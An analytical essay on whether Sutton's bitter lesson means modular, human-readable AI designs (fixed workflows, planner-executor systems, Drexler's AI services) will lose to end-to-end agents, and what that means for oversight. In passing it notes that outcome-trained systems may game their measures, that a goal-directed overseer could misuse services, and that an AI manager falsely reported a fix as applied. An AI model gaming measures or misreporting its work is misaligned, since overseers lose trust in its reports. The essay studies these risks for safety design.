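# The Bitter Lesson and Decomposed AI Designs: Can Modular Systems Stay Competitive?

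## The bitter lesson and the decomposed designs it is used against

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use more computation have in the long run beaten methods built on human knowledge. Rich Sutton drew it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from seventy years of research, with chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as the main cases. Sutton was advising researchers on what to work on, and did not discuss AI systems that engineers split into parts with assigned roles, such as one part that plans and another that carries out the plan. People have since used the claim to argue against such systems. They appeal to people who work on AI safety because a person can read what one part passes to the next and can limit what each part may do. The worry is that, because the division into parts is also a human design, these systems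 will fall behind as computation grows, and developers will replace them with single systems that learn everything from results and lack these safety features.

### Sutton's claim

Sutton's argument starts from a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. In his version, the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. If that cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. Sutton complains that most researchers work as if it would always buy the same amount. If that were true, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. The assumption does little harm over a typical project, but soon after that, far more computation becomes available, and the advantage goes to whichever method can use it.

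Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can take advantage of more computation. Search generates many possibilities and evaluates them, as a chess program does when it looks several moves ahead, so a faster machine can look further. Learning adjusts a system using data or experience, including games that a program plays against itself, so a faster machine can process more data and experience.

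The historical pattern has four steps, which Sutton numbers:

1. Researchers build their knowledge into a system.
2. The system improves in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

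Step 3 is the strongest claim. A plateau alone would only make hand-built knowledge a poor use of effort, but Sutton thinks that building it in also holds back further progress. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for scalable methods, they become attached to the approach they have worked on, and the added knowledge complicates a system so that it makes worse use of new computation. Sutton allows that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to.

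Sutton's argument rests on the view that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so people should build in only the methods by which a system can discover that complexity for itself. His broadest claim is that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He does not reject all structure, however. He notes without complaint that modern vision networks keep convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances, but he gives no rule for how much structure is too much.

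### What the essay leaves out

The knowledge that Sutton counts as wasted effort is all knowledge of how to do a task well, such as the special structure of chess, the workings of the human vocal tract, or the idea that vision consists of searching for edges. This is engineered domain knowledge, meaning beliefs about how to solve a task that people build into a system to improve its performance. A rule that a program may not send email, or must wait for approval before it spends money, is instead a safety constraint, a limit that people impose to prevent harm and that may well lower performance. The essay doesn't discuss such limits, deployment, or whether to build a system in one piece or several, and its examples gave Sutton no reason to.

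Sutton's essay also gives no time scale. Michael Nielsen, in undated notes on the essay, asks whether "ultimately" means five years, twenty or a hundred, and observes that a hybrid of domain knowledge and computation may still be the best choice over the next five to ten years. He treats the lesson as a heuristic, not an argument that holds in all circumstances. Drew Breunig argues in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that Sutton's fields all had an easily measured objective and plenty of data to learn from. A game of Go has a winner, and a speech recognizer's output can be checked against a transcript. In Breunig's experience, most organizations struggle to state their objectives clearly.

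People have extended the argument anyway, as Ethan Mollick did for office work in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, which compares two AI agents. The developers of Manus wrote hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to draw up a to-do list. OpenAI instead trained its ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and leaves the method to the system. Both agents drew the chart Mollick asked for, but when he wanted it as a working spreadsheet, only the ChatGPT agent's version was free of errors. One user's test of one task proves very little. The stronger argument is that improving Manus takes more careful handiwork, while improving ChatGPT agent takes more chips and more examples. Mollick left open whether organizations are too messy for OpenAI's approach to work.

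### The designs at stake

End-to-end training adjusts a whole system at once based on its final result, without people specifying any intermediate outputs. In a decomposed (or modular) design, people divide the system into modules, which are parts with assigned roles that pass results to one another. An interface is the point where one module passes its output to another, and the form that output must take.

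A system can be drawn as separate components without being modular in this sense. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organization that works on AI for reasoning, gives the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at chess, Go and shogi. It contains one network that turns observations into a "state", another that predicts the next state after an action, and another that estimates values and likely next moves. Training adjusts all three networks together to maximize reward, so the "state" that passes between them need not mean anything a person could read, even though the design looks like a model of the world with clear interfaces. Ought expects that once developers start tuning any system of meaningful parts as a whole to one overall score, the score will rise and soon nobody will be able to interpret the parts in isolation.

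Several designs try to keep the parts meaningful. One builds on AI services. As defined on the forum LessWrong, an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) introduced the term and contrasted services with a single agent pursuing open-ended goals. A structured workflow is a sequence of steps that people fix in advance, with models filling in individual steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, where predefined code controls the path, from agents, where the language model controls it. In a planner-and-executor design, one component decides what to do and another, with limited authority, does it. If the deciding component hands out work to several others and combines their results, it is an orchestrator.

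All of these need a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a language model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and sequence of calls. The model itself is called the backbone. A single agent also has a harness, though sometimes a very small one.

Bounded tasks are attractive for safety because people can test the component that does each one. Drexler notes that testing a component separately avoids the ambiguity of testing the same function inside an agent that has its own goals and perhaps a reason to deceive. When people can inspect what components pass to each other, they have grounds for trust besides a record of good results. Ought compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Ought also expects that a capable enough system judged only on outcomes will eventually game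 the measure.

Limited authority makes misuse easier to prevent and notice. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help synthesizing neurotoxins could set off a warning. Drexler did not think structure alone was sufficient, and warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behavior.

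### One bug, three designs

Suppose users of a Python library report that its settings loader crashes when the settings file is empty. The fix is two lines in one file.

A fixed workflow, in which the model never chooses what happens next, might handle it as *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) did, in three steps: localization, repair and patch validation. In localization, the program gives the model the bug report and an outline of the project's files, and the model ranks the files most likely to need a change. A text-similarity search adds a few more. The program then shows the model first only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, then the full code of the ones most likely to need a change, until the model has narrowed the search to a few places to edit. In repair, the model sees those places and the report and writes several candidate patches. In validation,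 the model writes tests meant to reproduce the crash, and the program runs them on the original code to check that they reproduce it. The program then ranks the patches by how they perform on those tests and on the project's existing ones.

A person can therefore read the list of suspect files, the edit locations, the candidate patches and the test results separately, and can stop the process after any of them. Code can also stop it, using the programmatic checks between steps that Anthropic describes. For example, a check might reject any edit location in a file that handles passwords. The model has no tools to delete a file or open a network connection. The code it writes runs only during validation, so that step should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command does no damage outside.

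The drawback of a fixed workflow is rigidity. If every patch fails because the localization step picked the wrong function, the workflow cannot go back and revise the diagnosis, a limitation that *PatchPilot* (2025) singles out. Rigidity can also be useful. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that the workflow systems it studied wrote a test to reproduce the bug on every task, while agents free to choose their own steps might go straight to a patch.

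*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) describes a planner-executor design that could be adapted. An expensive "manager" model works only with text and never opens the code. It reads the crash report and writes up to three errands, such as finding the loading function and reporting how it treats missing values. Cheaper "worker" models run the errands and send back summaries. The manager can ask for more, for at most three rounds, and then writes a plan that covers the cause, the exact changes and what to leave alone. A worker makes the changes, and the manager approves the patch or sends it back. The limits on errands and file access came from experience. In an early run, the manager produced 317 errands for a single bug and crashed the system, and managers with access to the files tended to hallucinate that the fix had already been applied.

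Liu's workers have full access to the project, so a developer would have to add the restriction on the executor. The executor could read any file while it explores, write only to the files that the plan names, and have no network connection. A person could then read the errands, summaries, plan and patch, and could veto the plan before anything changes, when a veto is most useful. The summaries are a weak spot because the manager sees the code only through them. An omission in a summary carries over into the plan, and a person who reads only the plan will miss it too.

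The single agent is the simplest design to describe. *mini-swe-agent*, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, gives a model a bash shell (a command line) as its only tool. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and appends the output to a running history, and the model writes the next command. For the crash, the model might search for the function, run it on an empty file, edit two lines and run it again, but the harness doesn't require these steps. The agent class is about 100 lines of Python.

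A person can read every command in order, require approval for each one, and reject the final patch. The harness runs each command independently, so a developer can easily sandbox them all. People can therefore inspect and control this design, but it has no separate diagnosis or plan that someone could approve before the editing starts, unless the model happens to write one. Approving commands one at a time is a poor substitute. Xia and colleagues noted that agents could take 30 or 40 turns on a bug, which made it very hard to find the turn where things went wrong.

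### Whether the pattern applies

Does the historical pattern predict that the workflow and the planner-executor design will lose to the agent with a shell? A design loses, or stops being competitive, when it performs so much worse for the cost that developers and users abandon it for a rival.

On the surface, decomposed designs seem to be the kind the bitter lesson warns against. The order "locate, repair, test" is how a programmer thinks debugging goes, and Liu modeled the manager and worker on how companies organize people. Both look like "how we think we think". The *mini-swe-agent* developers put great effort into special tools and interfaces in 2024, and a year later they wrote that more capable models need little of this. That resembles steps 2 and 3 of Sutton's pattern, but faster.

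The published scores do not answer the question. Agentless fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and *mini-swe-agent* later passed 74% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two results come from different sets of bugs and very different underlying models. SWE-bench uses the shell-only harness to compare language models, not harnesses. Liu's test is closer to a fair comparison, and in it the manager and workers fixed 124 of 200 bugs, against 120 for the expensive model working alone. A gap of four bugs is too small to rank the designs, but it suggests that dividing the labor need not reduce performance, at least with those models.

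How developers train a model is a separate choice from how they arrange it in use. *Agentless*, for example, uses a general model trained on huge amounts of data within a hand-built sequence of steps. Training can also be divided. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, distinguishes end-to-end training, in which one model learns planning and execution under a single objective, from modular training, in which only the planner receives the learning signal. Some developers prefer modular training because a single reward at the end gives little indication of which step contributed to the result.

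There are three positions on the question. The first is that end-to-end learning will displace decomposed designs because, as Richard Ngo argued in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), modules whose roles and interfaces people must specify, or even just understand, will be "very uncompetitive" with ones that a system learns freely. Ngo added that this is not an argument against modular AI as such. The second is that general models will serve as the parts of decomposed systems, so Sutton's lesson applies to what goes inside each part but does not settle how the parts are arranged. The third is that a safety constraint is not a belief about how to solve a task, and so is not the kind of knowledge whose failure Sutton recorded.

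## The case that end-to-end learning will displace decomposed designs

The argument that end-to-end learning will win starts from Sutton's history and adds a good deal to it. In its strongest form it combines Ngo's comments on Drexler with an older argument about AI tools and agents, and with the experience of engineers who build agents:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.
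2. Splitting a system into parts makes it safer only if people can specify, or at least understand, what each part does and what the parts pass to one another.
3. Many valuable tasks do not split into parts of that kind without a large loss of quality.
4. Different tasks call on many of the same abilities, so one system that has them all is more efficient than many systems that each have some.
5. A system that learns its own internal organization can find arrangements that people could neither design nor follow, and its advantage grows with computation.
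6. Developers could close the gap by making each part more capable, but a very capable part is itself hard to make safe.
7. Developers and users choose whatever performs best for its cost, and no law or agreement reliably stops them.

Therefore decomposed designs will either lose their users to end-to-end systems or keep them by giving up what made the designs safe.

### Strong services and weak services

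Most of these premises come from Ngo, who discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing about it. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo gives the post he was writing as an example of a task that weak services would struggle to share. His overall impression of Drexler's ideas came from reading and conversation, drew on much of his background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would divide up the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did understand it would work with another that wrote the essay. If the first service passed the second a summary, the summary would fix the understanding before the writing could change it.

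Something also has to work out which services to use for a new task and how to combine them, which Ngo thinks takes a broad understanding of the world. If developers train an overseer to do this, it would need superhuman planning ability and probably very long training episodes, so that it could learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. It is much harder to see how such an overseer could stay focused on its immediate task than how a translation service could. If it turned out to have goals, it could also use a full set of capable services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services, in which case they disagree about how well that version would compete.

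Stronger services have a different problem. Humans use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks, so a service that writes essays and one that does legal research would duplicate much of each other. A single system that did both would be more efficient, especially if it could learn new tasks quickly without retraining, as people do. But that system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense, and it would be the kind of general system that safety researchers were already worried about.

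OpenAI's products have moved in this direction. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes how the company combined two specialized agents into one. Deep Research read the web and wrote reports, and Operator used websites by clicking and typing. The merged agent has a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal that all share state. In introducing the interview, the host credited the merger with a "huge leap forward in capability." This is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but the merger is what we would expect if Ngo's argument is right.

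Competition may push people out of the system too. Ngo sees no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution. He expects separate narrow AIs to consolidate into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

Ngo's claim is narrower than the conclusion of the numbered argument. He was sympathetic to the idea that AI services will replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, and he thought a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expected unified agents, once built, to overtake such a design because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would optimize harder for self-improvement.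 He did not trust global coordination to stop people from building them. So evidence that decomposed systems do well today doesn't count for much against Ngo's view, since he expected them to do well at first.

### Modules that people can understand

Ngo objects to requiring that people specify or understand the modules, not to modules themselves. The human brain, for example, has lobes that nobody designed.

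He thinks Drexler cannot drop the requirement that each service perform a specific, known task, because the safety benefit comes from people knowing what the parts are for. If doing some useful computation were enough, each lobe of the brain would count as a service, and a collection of such services would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

Requiring a design to be human-specified restricts a system much more than requiring it to be human-comprehensible. For the crash in the settings loader, the developer of a human-specified design decides that one step will produce a ranked list of files and the next will produce patches. A system that only has to be human-comprehensible could learn its own steps and what to pass between them, provided that a person could understand the messages. With no restriction at all, the system might pass long lists of numbers between its parts, like the "state" inside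 MuZero. Ngo expects the unrestricted system to beat both of the others because he thinks people are not smart enough to understand how the best cognitive structures work. As evidence, he pointed out that even on the relatively simple tasks of 2019, end-to-end training was already beating other approaches and learned representations were beating human-made ones.

Ngo was less sure that the argument applies to iterated distillation and amplification. In this proposed training scheme, a person with AI assistants answers a hard question by splitting it up, a new model learns to imitate the result, and the process repeats with the new model as the assistant. He thought the scheme would suffer less because people only need to be able to do the smallest subtasks, and several layers of splitting above those can be incomprehensible. By his argument, this makes the scheme more competitive, but it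 also gives up some of the readability that attracts people to decomposition.

### Tools, agents and who designs the system

Gwern reached a similar conclusion earlier, drawing on economics and learning theory, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay compares "tool" AIs, which give people information or advice to act on, with "agent" AIs, which act on their own. A map application that suggests a route is a tool, and a car that drives the route is an agent. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools both in getting things done and in intelligence.

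The economic half matters here because many decomposed designs include a human approval step. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the parts that stay slow take up more of the total time. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast. Removing the human also saves a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to plan a change and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the person saves more than half.

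Human checks can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Gwern writes that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but that by around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, including mouse slips.

This part of the argument applies to human approval, not to decomposition itself. If software checks the planner's output before passing it to an executor, the delay can be tiny. A planner and executor that edit and run code without human approval together form one agent in Gwern's sense.

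Gwern argues that the methods an AI uses to learn to act in the world can also learn which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which data to train on, and how to arrange the neural network itself. Gwern sees no principled difference between choosing a training setting and choosing how many layers a network has, and thinks people make some of these choices by hand only because they are hard to automate. By the same reasoning, a learning process could choose the number of modules in a system and the messages between them, and a fixed workflow prevents it from doing so.

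Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and more. The same reasoning works for designs. Let $D$ be all possible designs, let $H$ be the ones whose parts people can understand, and let $V(d)$ be how well a design $d$ performs for its cost. Since every design in $H$ is also in $D$,

$$\max_{d \in H} V(d) \le \max_{d \in D} V(d).$$

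This is certainly true, but it helps the argument only a little, because it allows the two sides to be equal and doesn't establish how large the gap is if they are not. It also compares the best designs that exist, which may not be the best that a developer can find with a given budget, since a smaller set can be much easier to search. Gwern attaches a similar condition to the original proof, which assumes enough data for the agent to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the early losses. Gwern also concedes that the more flexible systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train, but claims that they do better in the end and that the gap probably grows as hardware improves and tasks get harder. According to Gwern's reading list, Drexler still expects narrow tools to win economically.

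### Adding structure and taking it away

Sutton's essay gives engineers little help in deciding how much structure to build into systems that have to work now. In a 2024 talk for *Stanford CS25*, a lecture series on transformers, Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, turned the bitter lesson into a rule about timing. He starts from a chart of Sutton's in which the same money buys ten times as much computation every five years, then plots performance against computation for different methods. A method with more built-in structure starts out ahead, because the structure makes up for missing computation, but later levels off. One with less structure does badly at first and then overtakes it, and one with still less overtakes both, but much later.

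The best amount of structure depends on how much computation is available, and a developer who always picked the least structure would spend years with a system that doesn't work. Chung advises adding the structures that today's computation and data require and removing them later, because they will become bottlenecks. He thinks the field is good at adding structures and bad at removing them. Researchers can get a paper out of adding a clever piece but get very little for taking it out.

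Chung's example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The original, which translated text, had an encoder that read the input and a decoder that generated the output using the encoder's final layer. Models such as GPT-3 use a decoder-only version, in which a single stack handles both input and output with the same parameters. Researchers thus abandoned a division of labor inside the system. This is weak evidence about human-readable interfaces, though, because the encoder passed the decoder only lists of numbers.

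Removing structure too early is also a mistake. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two 2023 programs that gave language models full autonomy before the models could handle it. If any error ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Human-directed coding tools were the sensible choice until models improved.

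Lance Martin (2025) describes removing structure from his open-source research assistant as models improved. Models in 2023 were unreliable at calling tools, so in late 2024 he released a fixed workflow without tool calls. An orchestrator split each request into the sections of a report, and workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel. Within months models had become good at using tools, but his workflow could not use that ability. It also split every request into sections, whether or not that suited the question. He switched to a set of agents that could plan their own research, but each one still wrote its own section, and the reports still came out disjointed. He fixed this by having the agents gather material first and then write the whole report in one step at the end.

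That last change fits Ngo's example well, since writing is the part of the job that needs an overall view. But Martin kept the division of labor for the research, and the finished system, still decomposed, scored 43.5 on a benchmark for research reports, which put it in the top ten. He concluded that developers should know what assumptions are built into their system's structure, re-evaluate that structure as models improve, and make it easy to remove.

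OpenAI went further with Deep Research, training a version of its o3 reasoning model end to end on hard browsing tasks, with a browser and a Python tool. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin recalls building agents at a startup the usual way, as a graph of operations with language models at some nodes and human-written logic connecting them. These agents were quick to prototype but broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models were also making decisions they had never been trained to make. Isa Fulford, also on the team, doubts that anyone could write a program as flexible as the strategies the Deep Research model learned. Tobin argues that "you get what you optimize for", so a system optimized directly for the result will beat one assembled from separate models.

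OpenAI sells the models that this approach favors, and Fulford said that much of Deep Research's analytical ability comes from o3 itself. Neither Fulford nor Tobin thinks end-to-end training suits everything. Fulford would still use a graph for a specific, predictable workflow. Tobin would put hard rules, such as a ban on touching a certain database, in human-written logic rather than train them into the model.

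By 2026 it had become common to advise developers to plan for removing hand-built structure. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* uses the slogan "Build to Delete". According to the article, Manus rebuilt its harness five times in six months, and Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools and got faster responses with fewer steps. Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, recommends hand-built structure for things that models can't do yet, as long as it is especially easy to remove. He would keep it permanently for simple jobs, such as a classification step in a pipeline, and for needs that training won't eliminate, such as retrying after a failure.

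Cheap computation makes it easier to justify replacing specialized components with a general one. In a 2025 talk covered by AI Engineer, an engineer named Sengottuvelu compared separate parsers for each vendor's spreadsheet files with a general agent that writes code to read any of them. By his tentative estimate, the agent used roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the parsers, and it probably still cost less than a dollar. A separate verifier checked its results, so even this general solution had more than one part.

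*The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* tells developers to make their architecture modular so that they can remove pieces later. "Modular" has a second meaning here, since it describes how the code is organized, and this kind of modularity makes any particular division of labor less permanent. If a planner-executor split is there for safety, a design that makes the split easy to remove also lets someone easily remove it for speed.

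Engineers disagree about how much of the harness better models will replace. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) lists planner-executor loops and allowlists (lists of the tools an agent may call) among a harness's components, and predicts that almost all of the harness "is going to dissolve into the next generation of models". McAteer expects models to absorb orchestration, tool selection and memory, but not permissions, because permissions that a model controls don't really restrict it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) tells developers to keep asking what they can stop doing, but recommends dedicated tools and user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Even for these actions, it describes an experimental mode that reduces the need for dedicated tools by having a second copy of Claude judge whether commands are safe. Another Anthropic team stopped dividing coding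 work into short sprints when a better model arrived, but kept its separate planner and evaluator.

### What comes from history and what is prediction

The premise about cheaper computation has the best historical support. Prices have fallen for a long time, and general methods did win in the fields Sutton chose. Further price declines are a forecast, though a fairly safe one over the next several years. Ngo's observation about end-to-end training in 2019 is also historical, and Martin and Tobin add real cases in which hand-built structure became a burden. But Martin and Tobin's cases cover a few products over a few years, and the underlying model changed along with the structure in each, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from removing structure.

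The other premises are mostly predictions. Some tasks, like Ngo's essay, don't divide well and others do, and nobody knows how the valuable work of the future will split between them. The claim that capable parts are hard to make safe depends on what "safe" means. Ngo is considering whether each service is safe individually, but a powerful executor that can write to only one file and has no network connection can do less damage than the same model without those limits, whatever its goals. The premise about competition assumes that safety doesn't affect what people buy or what the law allows. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

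The argument also assumes that a human-readable interface counts as built-in human knowledge, which Sutton never claimed. The second lesson of his essay comes closest, and the argument's supporters could reasonably cite it. There he warns researchers against building in simple ways of thinking about the contents of minds, and his examples include space, objects and "multiple agents". In context, "multiple agents" refers to the other agents in the world that an AI has to represent, not to an AI made of several agents.

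Sutton's reasoning does extend to fixed workflows such as "locate, repair, test". He wants the search for good approximations to be done "by our methods, not by us", but in a fixed workflow people have done that search. His reasoning therefore covers Ngo's first case, in which people specify the parts.

Sutton's history doesn't apply nearly as well to a system whose parts are only required to exchange messages that people can read. That requirement limits the form of the messages but leaves the system free to discover its own parts and way of working. Ngo could reply that the limit will hurt performance whatever the reason for it, and he may be right. But that is a separate claim about how much the best systems would lose by being understandable. Sutton doesn't address it, because he compares human discovery with machine discovery, not readable discoveries with unreadable ones.

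His examples are mixed on that point. In computer vision, features that networks learned for themselves outperformed ones that researchers had named and defined, which supports Ngo. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov won by searching enormous numbers of positions, but every line it considered was a sequence of ordinary chess moves that anyone who knew the rules could have read, though there were too many for anyone to read them all.

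Deep Research is a more recent mixed case. OpenAI trained it end to end, but users can still follow its citations and read a summary of its reasoning, because it works by searching the web and writing text. Ngo's prediction would come true for systems like this if developers let the model reason in a form that people can't read because doing so gave much better results.

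## The case that general models will serve as parts of decomposed systems

In *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* (2023), Drexler agrees that simple systems have beaten complex ones in areas from reinforcement learning to language processing. But he says that this lesson "concerns ML architectures rather than model applications", meaning that it is about how people build models, not what they do with them afterwards. A company that trains one big network on everything, then runs one copy as a planner and another as a critic, is still following Sutton's advice.

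### Learning and competence

The argument depends on separating two meanings of intelligence. We call children intelligent for how well they learn, and experts intelligent for what they can do. Drexler imagines an expert who takes a drug that prevents new long-term memories from forming. The expert would stop learning but could still solve hard problems, and we would still consider the expert intelligent.

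In people, learning and working are hard to separate, but AI developers separate them routinely. They train a model, freeze it, and release copies that don't change as they work. Even in reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system only during training, and the finished system works without them. So however broad the training was, developers can give a copy a narrow task, a fixed budget and no memory of earlier tasks.

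The separation is less clean than this suggests, because a model that can read the web and keep notes will pick up new facts as it works, even though its parameters never change. A researcher who had summarized the 2019 report for other safety researchers later gave the example of a frozen system planning a pandemic. It could learn the genetics it needed from textbooks, and nobody would see it try and fail first. Drexler treats memory as something designers control. He would let an engineering system add designs to a shared library, for instance, but would want people to be able to read and audit what it stored. He concedes that this may be hard to do without losing some capability.

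### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's 2019 report describes a world in which many such systems together can do any task, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service is bounded, but the collection includes the service of developing new services. When someone has a task that no existing service covers, a development service works out what the person wants, trains a new model or combines existing ones, tests the result and releases it. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new capabilities, so in his view the collection is general even if no single service is.

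AI research can also be split into loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires competence at everything, so AI could speed up AI research enormously without any system rewriting itself.

In this scheme, end-to-end training belongs inside individual services. Drexler asked what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research together, since someone would have to find inputs, outputs and objectives that trained every task well. He also thought that separate competences would transfer better. For example, a system that learned only from roads would seldom see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so a driving system would do better to draw on a separate model of how people behave.

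Drexler cited a 2017 translation system as evidence that dividing labor is efficient. A managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands, and the experts specialized during training without being assigned specialties. This is good evidence for specialization, but it does little to support the kind of division that helps safety. The experts specialized in what Drexler himself called peculiar aspects of the text, so they are more like the brain lobes in Ngo's comparison than like services with known jobs.

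### What language models changed

GPT-2 came out about a month after the report, and its successors did much of what Drexler had found hard to imagine. A single network trained on one simple objective, predicting the next piece of text, learned to translate, converse and write code. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a LessWrong essay, excuses him for leaving such models out because fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular use) had become popular for language models only months earlier. It also credits him with expecting millions of AIs rather than one huge unified system.

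In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and conceded some points. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, because it would need the equivalent of every service plus the means to coordinate them, and combining them in one system would only hide that complexity. Language models showed how one system could have broad abilities, and he wrote that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He added that general agents now looked easier to achieve than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them.

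Drexler still favors separate roles, but his reason has changed. In 2019 he thought that specialized parts would win because general ones were so hard to build. Now that general models exist, he argues that they make it cheap to divide up work, or as he puts it, "Generality facilitates specialization." If two roles are similar, a developer may need only two prompts. If they differ more, the developer can fine-tune the model for each and spread the cost over many copies. Cross-checks use computing time rather than paid staff. Drexler thinks that one model's ability to do a whole job is no reason to give up the transparency and safety of separate roles, since the same model can help design the roles and then fill them all.

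One answer is that a split can be easy to set up and still hurt the result. If both services in Ngo's essay example used the same strong model, both could grasp the idea, but the one that writes would still have only the other's summary to work from.

### Separate roles, as in large human projects

Drexler calls his preferred arrangement the open agency model, where "agency" means something more like an organization than an agent. His everyday example is planning a trip. Several models, or several runs of one model, might each propose an itinerary for the traveler's dates and budget, while others look for missed connections and hidden costs. The traveler picks one, and an agent with a spending limit makes the reservations. If a flight sells out, the plan goes back for revision. The booking agent doesn't decide where the traveler goes, and the models that proposed the itineraries can't spend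 money.

For narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as board games and driving, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and harmless. He cares more about projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which take many skills over a long period. The model specifies only the roles and how they relate. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence", he writes, so one very capable AI model could fill all of them.

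His main evidence is that people already work this way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 summary of two years of essays, he points out that planning teams, decision-makers, operating units and monitors got spacecraft to the Moon although nobody understood the whole project. This precedent is weaker than it looks, since people divide up large projects partly because one person can't know or do everything, and a model trained on much of what people have written is less limited in that way. But people also divide work for accountability, which would matter even if one person could do everything. A company may bar the person who makes payments from auditing the accounts, for example, however capable that person is.

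Drexler also has a partial answer to Gwern's argument that human approval becomes the bottleneck as AI gets faster. He expects people to hand over control of tactical decisions, where speed matters most, such as guiding a missile or trading stocks within fractions of a second. Strategic decisions leave more time, so a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a person excellent options. He cites U.S. nuclear strategy as an example of slow planning that allows fast action, since officials have revised it over decades and it still provides for an immediate response. This answer works when the valuable decisions are slow, but it doesn't help with a coding agent that needs approval every few minutes.

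The open agency model also requires less readability than Ngo assumed. Plans must consist of concrete actions because other components carry them out, and Drexler would reject plans with poor explanations. A reply in the discussion of *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* allows for unreadable messages between the models that draft and test proposals. This should reduce performance less than making every message readable would, but it is less safe because people might approve a plan without learning the real reasons for it.

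### Four ways to combine training and deployment

If training and deployment are separate choices, there are four combinations. Modular training here means training the parts separately, each on its own data or objective.

| | Deployed as one system | Deployed in separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained as one model** | A public chatbot that takes any request | One general model that acts as proposer under one prompt and as critic under another |
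| **Trained in parts** | Specialist models that pass each other internal vectors | Biomni, a language model that directs separately built biomedical tools |

Drexler blames much of the misbehavior of early chatbots on the kind of deployment in the top left corner, where anyone can use the system for anything. Such a system has to behave well in every possible situation, and he thinks it's much easier to make the same model behave well in one role. *Agentless*, the bug-fixing workflow, belongs in the top right corner.

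The bottom row comes from Drexler's 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, which describes both examples. Developers can train models separately and then join them with adapters, small added networks that translate one model's internal vectors into a form another can use. The result may work as a single system that is no easier to interpret than one trained as a whole. In Biomni, built at Stanford, a language model has access to 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, and some of the packages contain language or vision models.

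The bitter lesson applies mainly to the choice between the rows. Sutton's cases are evidence against training in parts when people decide what each part should produce, as vision researchers once did when they designed systems to detect edges. They are much weaker evidence against Biomni, because the developers of each model inside it could have followed Sutton's advice. They give no reason to prefer the chatbot to the proposer and critic.

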